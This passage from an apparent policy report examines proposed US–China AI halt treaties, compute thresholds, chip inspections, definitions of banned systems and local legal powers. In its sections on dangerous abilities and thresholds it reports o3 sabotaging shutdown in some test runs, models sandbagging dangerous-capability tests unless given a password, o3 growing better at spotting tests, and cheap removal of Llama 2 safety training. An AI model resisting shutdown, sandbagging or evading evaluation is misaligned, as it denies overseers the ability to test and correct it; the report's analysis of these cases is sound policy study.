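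If a race makes the danger much worse, a government should stop even while its rival builds, because joining the race would lower its result from −30 to −40. An American president who believed this would have reason to support a national ban without waiting for China.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks the danger is small, it will build advanced AI unless somebody can punish it, and its rival will expect that and build it too. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Donald Trump still seemed unworried in November 2026, when he called AI "almost completely good", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

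Real countries are also not equally matched, and the one in the lead gives up more by stopping. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. China may therefore be easier to persuade than the United States.

### The institute's draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, and the agreement would be open to as many countries as possible. Keeping the council small would let it change the rules quickly.

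*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A new International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the inspections. Smaller countries would probably prefer this arrangement, but a simple majority of the council could send inspectors to a suspected American or Chinese site over that government's objection, and neither government is likely to accept that.

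The two texts share most of their numbers. The limit on post-training (any further training of an existing model) comes from the website's version. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that many AI companies have used.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Approval beforehand and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
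| Post-training with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The limit would have made it illegal to train two well-known models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using existing models.

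A developer that wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and let inspectors see the data. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the request is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Two-thirds of the council could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, which partly answers the objection that a halt would block cures.

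The same draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore only have to show that the developer broke the limits, and don't have to prove what an unfinished model would have become.

The rule on chips would take effect within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to declare anything. At half their full speed, sixteen would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an undeclared cluster of that size would be a slow way to train a banned model from scratch. But it could reach the limit for post-training in about five months, so someone who had downloaded a powerful model could change it considerably without owning enough chips to declare.

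### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they want them because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. By their figures, it has fallen by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, when anyone could train it without approval, and eventually a home computer would be enough.

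Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing power. The draft would therefore ban research on more capable general-purpose AI and research that could defeat the inspections, but allow work on specific applications. For example, a university group could still improve software that reads X-rays but could not publish a more efficient way to train a general language model.

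Few earlier proposals went this far. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed a ban on developing systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, along with emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and negotiations to set up an agency. Scher and colleagues propose much the same central rule but give far more weight to research and to finding chips that companies already own. A simple cap would be easier to negotiate, but if algorithms kept improving, it would lose its effect within a few years unless the parties kept lowering it.

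### Countries outside the agreement

The parties would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed out. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join if the United States and China lead, because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure. If a country refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or the airstrikes that Yudkowsky wrote about in 2023.

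Such threats might work against a small country but would be far less believable against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. If either left the agreement, the main consequence would be that the other resumed AI development as well. For these two most important members, the agreement would depend mostly on each preferring a joint halt over a race.

A country could also leave the agreement quickly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could pass 10²⁴ operations in about six hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and chip factories could extend the warning time to a decade or more. They rejected this option to preserve the safe uses of today's AI, and are optimistic that strong inspections would be enough.

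### How inspectors would check

The draft depends on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Checking would go roughly as follows.

1. **Find the existing chips.** Owners report what they have. Intelligence agencies compare the reports with sales records and electricity use, and follow up tips from whistleblowers.
2. **Follow the new ones.** Inspectors count chips as they leave the factory, so that each later turns up where its owner says it is.
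3. **Bring them together.** Owners move large clusters to declared sites, which inspectors might have to be able to reach within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.
4. **Check what they are doing.** Inspectors determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need regular physical access, and later devices built into the chips might do part of the work.
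5. **Check how developers train.** In approved training runs, developers use methods from an agreed list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had been doing banned research.
6. **Watch the researchers.** Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

Some proposals would skip the search for existing chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that a hidden stock large enough to train a banned model is dangerous, even if it is a small share of the world's chips. They also doubt that owners would voluntarily report all their chips. Each government would assume that the other was hiding some.

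Inspections could expose trade secrets even if every country complies with the agreement, because an inspector who can read a company's training code can also copy its ideas. Neither the United States nor China would welcome the other's officials in its most valuable laboratories. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows inspectors only supervised, logged access to data.

### Hidden chips, scattered training and cheap research

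A thousand H100s at half speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. At 2025 prices they would cost about $31 million. With cooling, they would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what the average data centre proposed for Seattle would have used. A factory can use that much power, so an inspector looking at electricity bills or satellite images would have no particular reason to suspect the building.

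Chips already go missing on this scale through smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 140 clusters of a thousand chips each. The buyers were evading American export rules, which their own government had little reason to enforce. Under an agreement, China would have promised to look for such chips, which might make smuggling by companies harder but might not make it harder to hide chips with the government's help.

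Counting chips at the factory is easiest while a few suppliers make nearly all the advanced ones, but that is changing. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy, because China is trying to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is many years behind. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and would have to trust that there were no other factories.

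Developers can also spread training over many sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on up to 112 H100s in five countries. Each machine held eight of the chips, half the number that people may keep undeclared under the draft. Training took about 6 × 10²² operations, six times the level at which the draft requires approval. The draft covers this case because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. But an inspector at any one site would have seen only a computer small enough to be legal on its own.

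Training spread across many sites is still less of a threat than a hidden data centre. INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than the frontier models of its time, and 112 chips at half speed would need about seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations. A violator would also have to keep many sites secret instead of one, and the traffic between them might reveal them.

Small-scale research is the hardest violation to detect, because two people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would expose some of this research, more easily in a country where people can speak freely than in one where the state itself runs the secret project. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust if somebody found an approach to AI that needed far fewer chips.

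Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from using it. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model's practice attempts, which looks similar to serving customers. An inspector who saw only how busy the chips were could mistake one for the other.

### What researchers have tested

Engineers have tested parts of the system, mostly on a small scale. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, describes a method in which a developer records its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. A checker then repeats short stretches of the training to see whether the results match. The method caught a wide range of attempted deceptions, but the language models tested were far smaller than those an agreement would limit. It also can't check training that the developer doesn't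 declare.

A similar check exists for models in use. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, compares a model's answers with those a trusted copy would give from the same starting conditions. Within 300 tokens, or about 200 words, this method could reliably detect when a provider had secretly substituted a cruder version. Inspectors could use it to confirm that chips were serving customers, as their owner claimed.

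Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so it is of little use against a government that wants to hide its chips, though it is enough for an honest company that wants to know where its own are.

Devices for monitoring chips without constant visits are still largely proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six fairly independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and interviews with staff. If all six worked, cheating would be difficult because a cheat would have to defeat each of them. But the paper warns that some of the technology does not exist yet and that some of the rest has not been tested against a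 determined opponent. A state has far more money and skill for defeating a monitoring device than the researchers who have tried so far.

### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Campaigners often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while they distrusted each other. This was possible partly because each could see much of what the other had. They could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and a treaty could set exact limits on what each side kept. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the ships to be scrapped.

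Nuclear activity also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can test the cloths for particles of enriched uranium too small to see. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground test. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. The model is a file that somebody can copy onto a drive and carry out of the building, and the chips that trained it look the same afterwards.

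| What inspectors look for | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Uranium and plutonium, which are radioactive | Chips, which are also in ordinary commercial use |
| Large facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres, visible from their power lines and heat |
| Evidence of banned work | Particles and earth tremors | Computer records, which the owner controls |
| The finished product | Warheads and missiles | A file that anyone can copy |

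AI is easier to inspect than uranium in one respect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while many countries have uranium in the ground. Large data centres are also hard to conceal. The comparison with uranium therefore works quite well for large quantities of chips, but poorly for how people use them.

Even nuclear inspectors missed the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before 1991 while they were visiting its declared sites. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, but If Anyone Builds It points out that India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it and that North Korea did so after leaving. Most people still count the treaty as a success, because the world has survived with nine nuclear powers. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, an AI agreement would have to prevent every such failure.

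Biological weapons are a closer comparison for AI research. The 1972 convention that banned them has no inspectors, partly because laboratories that can make the weapons can also make vaccines. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments suspected this for years but could not prove it.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

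The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but so far about incidents and military use rather than limits on training. An incident channel lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong. Unlike a limit on training, it does not require either government to stop anything or reveal where its chips are.

The talks go back to a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent wanted above all to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little had followed from that agreement.

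Chinese and American officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents. The American statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

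How the channel would work was still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents. Otherwise, officials in Washington might learn of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face from the news, too late to warn anyone.

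Bessent had a somewhat wider agenda. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests is closer to what an agreement on limits would need, because inspectors from both countries would have to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But it would not commit either side to holding back a model that fails.

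Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Outsiders would find it very hard to check compliance, since a general can approve a machine's recommendation without reading it.

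The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How far they are from limits

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The draft agreement, which would put foreign inspectors in American data centres, is almost exactly what he was rejecting. The Sanders–Casar bill includes an instruction to seek international agreements, but this would not change his mind, since he would also have to sign the bill.

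Chinese officials sound more willing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that his government wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. However, neither statement includes an offer to cap training or admit inspectors. A country that is behind also has an interest in rules that slow the leader.

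American policy on chips makes an agreement harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips from abroad, and China objected. The draft would have both countries declare all their large clusters to each other. China would then be giving the United States a list of targets for its next restrictions, unless the United States agreed to lift some existing restrictions in return.

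Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most US-China relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up and so has a reason to continue developing advanced AI. He still sees value in the talks because they could help both governments understand the risks. If both came to see the danger as large, each would have more reason to stop when the other did.

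Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding limits as political support grows. Nuclear arms control developed this way. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed on the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972. If limits on AI also took nine years and algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time.

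## Defining the banned system, detecting it and ending the ban

A developer can obey a ban only if it can tell which systems the ban covers, preferably before building one. Drafters have tried to identify the prohibited system by the harm it could do, its general ability, particular dangerous abilities, and the computing power used to train it. The Sanders–Casar bill uses all four in different places.

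| What the law bans | When a developer could know it was in breach | How it could obey the wording but evade the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A system able to disempower humanity | With confidence, only after the system had tried | Avoid any test that might reveal the ability |
| A system that exceeds people in most fields | After testing a nearly finished model in many fields | Sell several specialist models that work together |
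| A system with a named ability, such as resisting shutdown | After tests, which can begin during training | Train the model to pass the tests |
| A system above a compute threshold | Before training starts | Stop just below the threshold and improve the model in other ways |

### A system able to disempower humanity

In *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a lawyer criticises proposals to ban whatever could lead to human extinction, because if only extinction can prove that a system was illegal, nobody will be left to enforce the law. Other laws can apply before any harm occurs. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Under US export controls, a company that supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever it intended. The lawyer also cites European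 product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was, but this is a weaker example because somebody normally has to suffer damage before claiming.

The criticism applies only partly to the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill covers systems that are *able* to disempower humanity, so officials could act before one did. But they would need evidence of that ability, and they couldn't safely get it by letting a system try to overthrow a government. Testers could use simulations to check whether a system can do parts of the task, such as breaking into a power company or copying itself to new servers. They would then have to judge whether a system that passed these tests could disempower humanity. Dean Ball, who doubts that AI could cause extinction, might sincerely conclude that no system meets the definition, while Max Tegmark might conclude that several do.

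A company could also avoid testing its systems. The bill's prison terms apply to reckless violations, and an executive who has seen no alarming test results can more easily deny knowing about a risk. A ban of this kind therefore needs to require companies to test.

### A system that exceeds people in most fields

The result of a test of general ability depends on how officials count fields. Suppose a regulator lists 100 fields and bans any model that beats people in more than half of them. A model that beats people in 49, including medicine, is legal. If the regulator then splits medicine into 20 specialties and the model beats people in all of them, its total rises to 68 of 119 fields, or 57 percent, and it becomes illegal without having changed.

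Developers would therefore need an official list of fields and a stated human standard for each. A company could then use the list to avoid the ban by training five models that each beat people in a fifth of the fields and adding a small program that sends every question to the right model. Customers would hardly notice the difference. The law could treat models that work together as one system, but officials would then have to decide whether a chatbot and another company's search engine are also one system.

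The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI, defines superintelligence more narrowly. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the definition as a combination of long-term autonomy, general ability and the capacity to evade human control. A system must have all three, so a developer might escape the definition by having a person approve the system's next step every hour. This loophole matters less in a bill about evaluation than it would in a ban.

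In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, TsviBT asks whether fuzzy definitions of AGI matter, since the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. The lawyer's answer is that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. Murder also carries a prison sentence, so people have good reason to stay well within the law. Companies that face only fines are more likely to go right up to the edge of what is legal, as they do with tax.

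The lawyer expects a ban on AGI to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets them build these systems internally and relies mainly on fines. This prediction fits Bloomington's ordinance well, but not the Sanders–Casar bill, which also covers development and threatens executives with prison. A vague definition in that bill might make cautious executives stop well short of what it bans, provided the courts accepted such a vague criminal law.

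### A system with a named dangerous ability

The lawyer would prefer a ban on specific precursors, such as a system copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale, or systematically deceiving people. This approach follows nuclear arms control, which uses precise figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

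These figures are less like bans than the lawyer suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan inspections, because a country might be able to make a bomb from that much material. Countries are allowed to hold more for civilian use. The missile figure comes from an arrangement among exporting countries, not a treaty. The figures measure materials and machines, so they are more like a compute threshold than a test for deception.

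A test for an ability needs a threshold for how often a model must show it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them to allow a shutdown if one came. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A law could classify o3 as resisting shutdown or as mostly complying, depending on the threshold.

If a single failure is enough, the result depends on how many tests the developer runs. A model that resists on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of passing 100 runs, but only about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000. A company could therefore improve its chances by testing less, unless the law set the number of runs.

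Developers can also train models to pass tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that they had trained o3 to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the model also became better at recognising when it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained some of the improvement.

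A dishonest developer could also train a model to hide dangerous abilities from officials. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in *AI Sandbagging* (2024), trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password. Such a model would appear harmless to an official who tested it without the password.

Incidents outside the laboratory also provide evidence, and a company cannot prepare for them in this way. According to Congress Docket, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts loss of control, scheming and threats to critical infrastructure as "adverse" incidents, along with attempts at them. Including attempts is sensible because a failed attempt can reveal a dangerous system before it does damage, although this evidence appears only after the system has tried something.

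### Counting the operations

Compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can estimate well before training starts. For most language models the total is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a little shorter than a word. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

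At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. That is just under the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵, which the developer would reach at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer could stay legal by stopping at 15 trillion, and the model would probably be only slightly less capable.

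A developer can also build a much larger model without performing more operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every token had passed through every parameter, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. DeepSeek used this design to save money, but a company could also use it to stay under a legal limit.

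### What an inspector could notice

The time needed to reach 10²⁵ operations depends on the chips and on how fully the developer uses them. The table assumes 50 percent utilisation, as do Scher and colleagues in their cost estimates. Nvidia's B200 chip is newer than its H100, and both work faster with 8-bit numbers than with the more precise 16-bit ones.

| Chip and number format | Top speed, operations a second | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
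|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 231 days | 23 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 103 days | 10 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 51 days | 5 days |

At 30 percent utilisation, each run would take two-thirds longer.

Training a banned system on a thousand H100 chips would take more than seven months, which would give an inspector time to find the building, even though it could be mistaken for a small factory. A site with ten thousand B200 chips would be easy to find because it would draw roughly 20 megawatts, about the size at which Seattle's moratorium on data centres applies. However, the developer could start and finish the training there between two monthly inspections.

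Inspectors could still rule out some violations with simple arithmetic. If 10,000 H100s had run for only a week since the last visit, they could not have performed more than about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision, even at full speed. But the developer might have begun training a model at another site and moved it to this one unfinished. Inspectors would therefore need records of the model's training at every site, as well as a count of the chips.

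### How a threshold ages

Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute threshold will eventually miss models more dangerous than ones it covered at first. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after two years a developer could get an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, a ninth as many.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year.

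| Assumed rate | Share of today's compute needed after two years | Operations then needed for what takes 10²⁵ today |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | About three-tenths | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Falls to a third each year | One-ninth | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Falls to a quarter each year | One-sixteenth | 6 × 10²³ |
| Halves every 5 months | About one twenty-eighth | 3.6 × 10²³ |

A single rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the main improvements had helped large models much more than small ones. If so, a threshold would become outdated more slowly for developers who can afford only small training runs.

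If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the middle estimate, the secretary in the Sanders–Casar bill would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually to keep covering the same abilities. After two cuts, it would cover DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released by 2025. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill starts at 10²⁶ operations and would be slower to adjust, because Congress would have to approve a rule from the Energy Secretary to change the definition, according to Congress Docket.

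Drafters have also started from very different figures. According to thezvi in *RTFB*, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, began at 10²⁴ operations. The bill classed systems below that level as "low-concern", but it applied the figure only "initially" so that regulators could revise it. It also counted only the compute used in the final training run, so a developer might have left out earlier experiments, even though it can learn from them how to train the final model more efficiently.

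### How many models exceed 10²⁵ operations

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models from 12 developers that were trained with over 10²⁵ operations. The first was GPT-4 in 2023. During 2024, companies announced about two a month, and at that pace the total would pass 60 by the end of 2026. The count is uncertain because many developers no longer publish the compute they use, so Epoch has to estimate it from other evidence.

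*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. A new department could probably monitor 30 models individually, but 300 would be much harder, and lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would add more. The paper also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. This would cover a manageable number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year. However, the threshold would rise as the leading developers trained larger models, so it would not stop AI from becoming more capable overall.

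### What training compute leaves out

Legal scholars use the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose wording does not match its purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's page *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* mentions compute thresholds as a possible example. A threshold on training compute is meant to limit dangerous abilities, but developers can make a system more capable in ways that add little to the compute counted.

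One is further training of an existing model. DeepSeek reported that the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3's final training run. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming. If the developer of the 9 × 10²⁴ model used a twentieth more compute for similar training, the total would rise only to 9.45 × 10²⁴ and the model would still be legal.

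A developer can also have a small model learn from a large model's answers, a method called distillation. If officials count only the small model's own training, they miss the compute that produced those answers. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI partly address this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A US department could adopt the same rule, although a company that bought the answers might not know how much compute was used to produce them.

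The training threshold does not count the computation a model uses when it runs. In 2024 OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. The same trained model solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 83 percent when it made 64 attempts at each and gave the most common answer. The threshold also does not count how many copies of a model are working at once, so it would treat a single chatbot and the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July exercise in the same way.

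Published weights create a different difficulty because people other than the developer can change the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. No plausible compute threshold would catch so little extra training. The early summary by Sanders and Casar partly addressed this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level ability. That wording makes the first developer responsible for what others could predictably do, but the sponsors' September press release in Orlando Advocate omits it.

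Despite these gaps, officials can use compute to choose which developers to examine, then use tests of ability to decide which models may continue. A small developer would then avoid most of the paperwork, but one with an unusually efficient method might also avoid examination. Whistleblowers and incident reports could reveal some of those cases.

### Who decides that the danger has passed

The exit conditions in the proposals range from a claim nobody could prove to an administrative task.

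| Condition for ending the halt | Who would decide | On what evidence | Could it be met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is guaranteed not to present an extinction risk (Bloomington's resolution) | Not specified, presumably Congress | Not specified | No, if "guaranteed" means certain |
| Broad scientific consensus and strong public support (Statement on Superintelligence) | Not specified | Probably surveys and polls, or a vote | Possibly, after many years |
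| 99.9999 percent certainty that the technology is safe (Bloomington's ordinance, as drafted) | Scientists, whom somebody would have to choose | A calculation of the risk | Perhaps on paper |
| A fully staffed department with clear rules (Sanders–Casar pause) | The department, or a court in a dispute | Staff records and published rules | Yes, if Congress provides the money |

Congress could apply Bloomington's guarantee less strictly, as a demand for very strong evidence, but the council didn't specify how strong. One legislator might accept a year of successful tests, while another might reject any evidence that left some doubt.

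Scientific consensus is a more realistic condition because scientists sometimes reach one without being certain. They are far from one now, judging by the median risk estimate of 10 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Even if "broad" meant that nine in ten researchers thought the risk was acceptably small, somebody would still have to decide which researchers to ask. Employees of AI companies know the systems best but also gain the most if the ban ends.

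Agreement about a method might not be enough either. Scientists could agree that a careful developer can build superintelligence safely but doubt that a particular company would be that careful. Public support can also change quickly after an accident or a medical breakthrough, and the signatories did not say how long it must last. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a way to implement such a prohibition and think the halt could last decades. Their plan at least includes an Executive Council that could decide whether to end it.

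The figure of 99.9999 percent is more precise than testing could support. Demanding such a low risk is not absurd, because with 8 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. But to show with 95 percent confidence that something fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure, and nobody could run those trials if a single failure might kill everyone.

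Scientists could instead calculate the risk from a theory of how the system works. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain the limits of this approach in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose the calculated risk is one in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the theory or the arithmetic is wrong. The calculation cannot justify confidence that the risk is so low, because the chance of an error is a thousand times larger than the calculated risk.

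The condition for ending the Sanders–Casar pause is the easiest to check, but it concerns the regulator rather than the technology. A department could hire its staff and publish its rules while alignment remained as poorly understood as before. This condition is reasonable if the pause is meant to allow time to write rules. For people who want a halt until developers can control what they build, it would be adequate only if the rules were strict enough.

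The U.S. Senate bill to halt data centre construction has a similar weakness, because Congress could end the halt by passing a weak law and declaring that it protects the public.

A more practical condition for ending the ban would name the body that decides, list the tests a developer has to pass, and set regular review dates. Lawmakers could then argue about particular tests instead of the meaning of "safe". The body would have to run the tests itself and keep some of them secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

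## What cities, states and Congress have the legal power to ban

Even with a workable definition and test, a government needs the legal power to pass a ban. In the United States, a city gets its powers from its state. A state can pass almost any law that neither the Constitution nor Congress rules out, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. No court is known to have ruled on a ban on AGI or superintelligence, so lawyers have to argue from cases on other subjects, such as pork, encryption software and nuclear power.

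### What Indiana lets its cities do

Indiana's cities once had only the powers the state expressly gave them and any that those powers implied, a limit known as Dillon's Rule. The state first gave its cities a form of home rule in 1971, and the Home Rule Act of 1980 expressly abolished Dillon's Rule. Indiana Code's *Home Rule* gives a city all powers "necessary or desirable in the conduct of its affairs", whether or not a statute lists them, and requires courts to resolve any doubt in the city's favour. A city lacks a power only if the state constitution or a statute expressly denies the power or gives it to another body.

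This supports Rollo's claim that Bloomington could act because no state law covered superintelligence. The ordinance covered the supply of a product to local customers, which is an ordinary subject for a city. That is a response to a company that might argue that the Act is about "local affairs" and that human extinction isn't one.

The Act also withholds some powers, and several of these limits affect the ordinance.

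| What a city may not do | Consequence for Bloomington |
|---|---|
| Fine anyone more than $2,500 for a first violation | The council had already chosen the maximum |
| Imprison anyone for violating an ordinance | Executives would risk only money |
| Make the law for civil actions between private persons | The council could not give residents a new right to sue AI companies |
| Regulate conduct that a state agency regulates | No effect now, but a state AI regulator could displace the ban |
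| Impose duties on another political subdivision | The county and the school district could ignore the ban |
| Order or conduct an election | No public vote before repeal |
| Act outside its boundaries | No ban on training a model in the next town |

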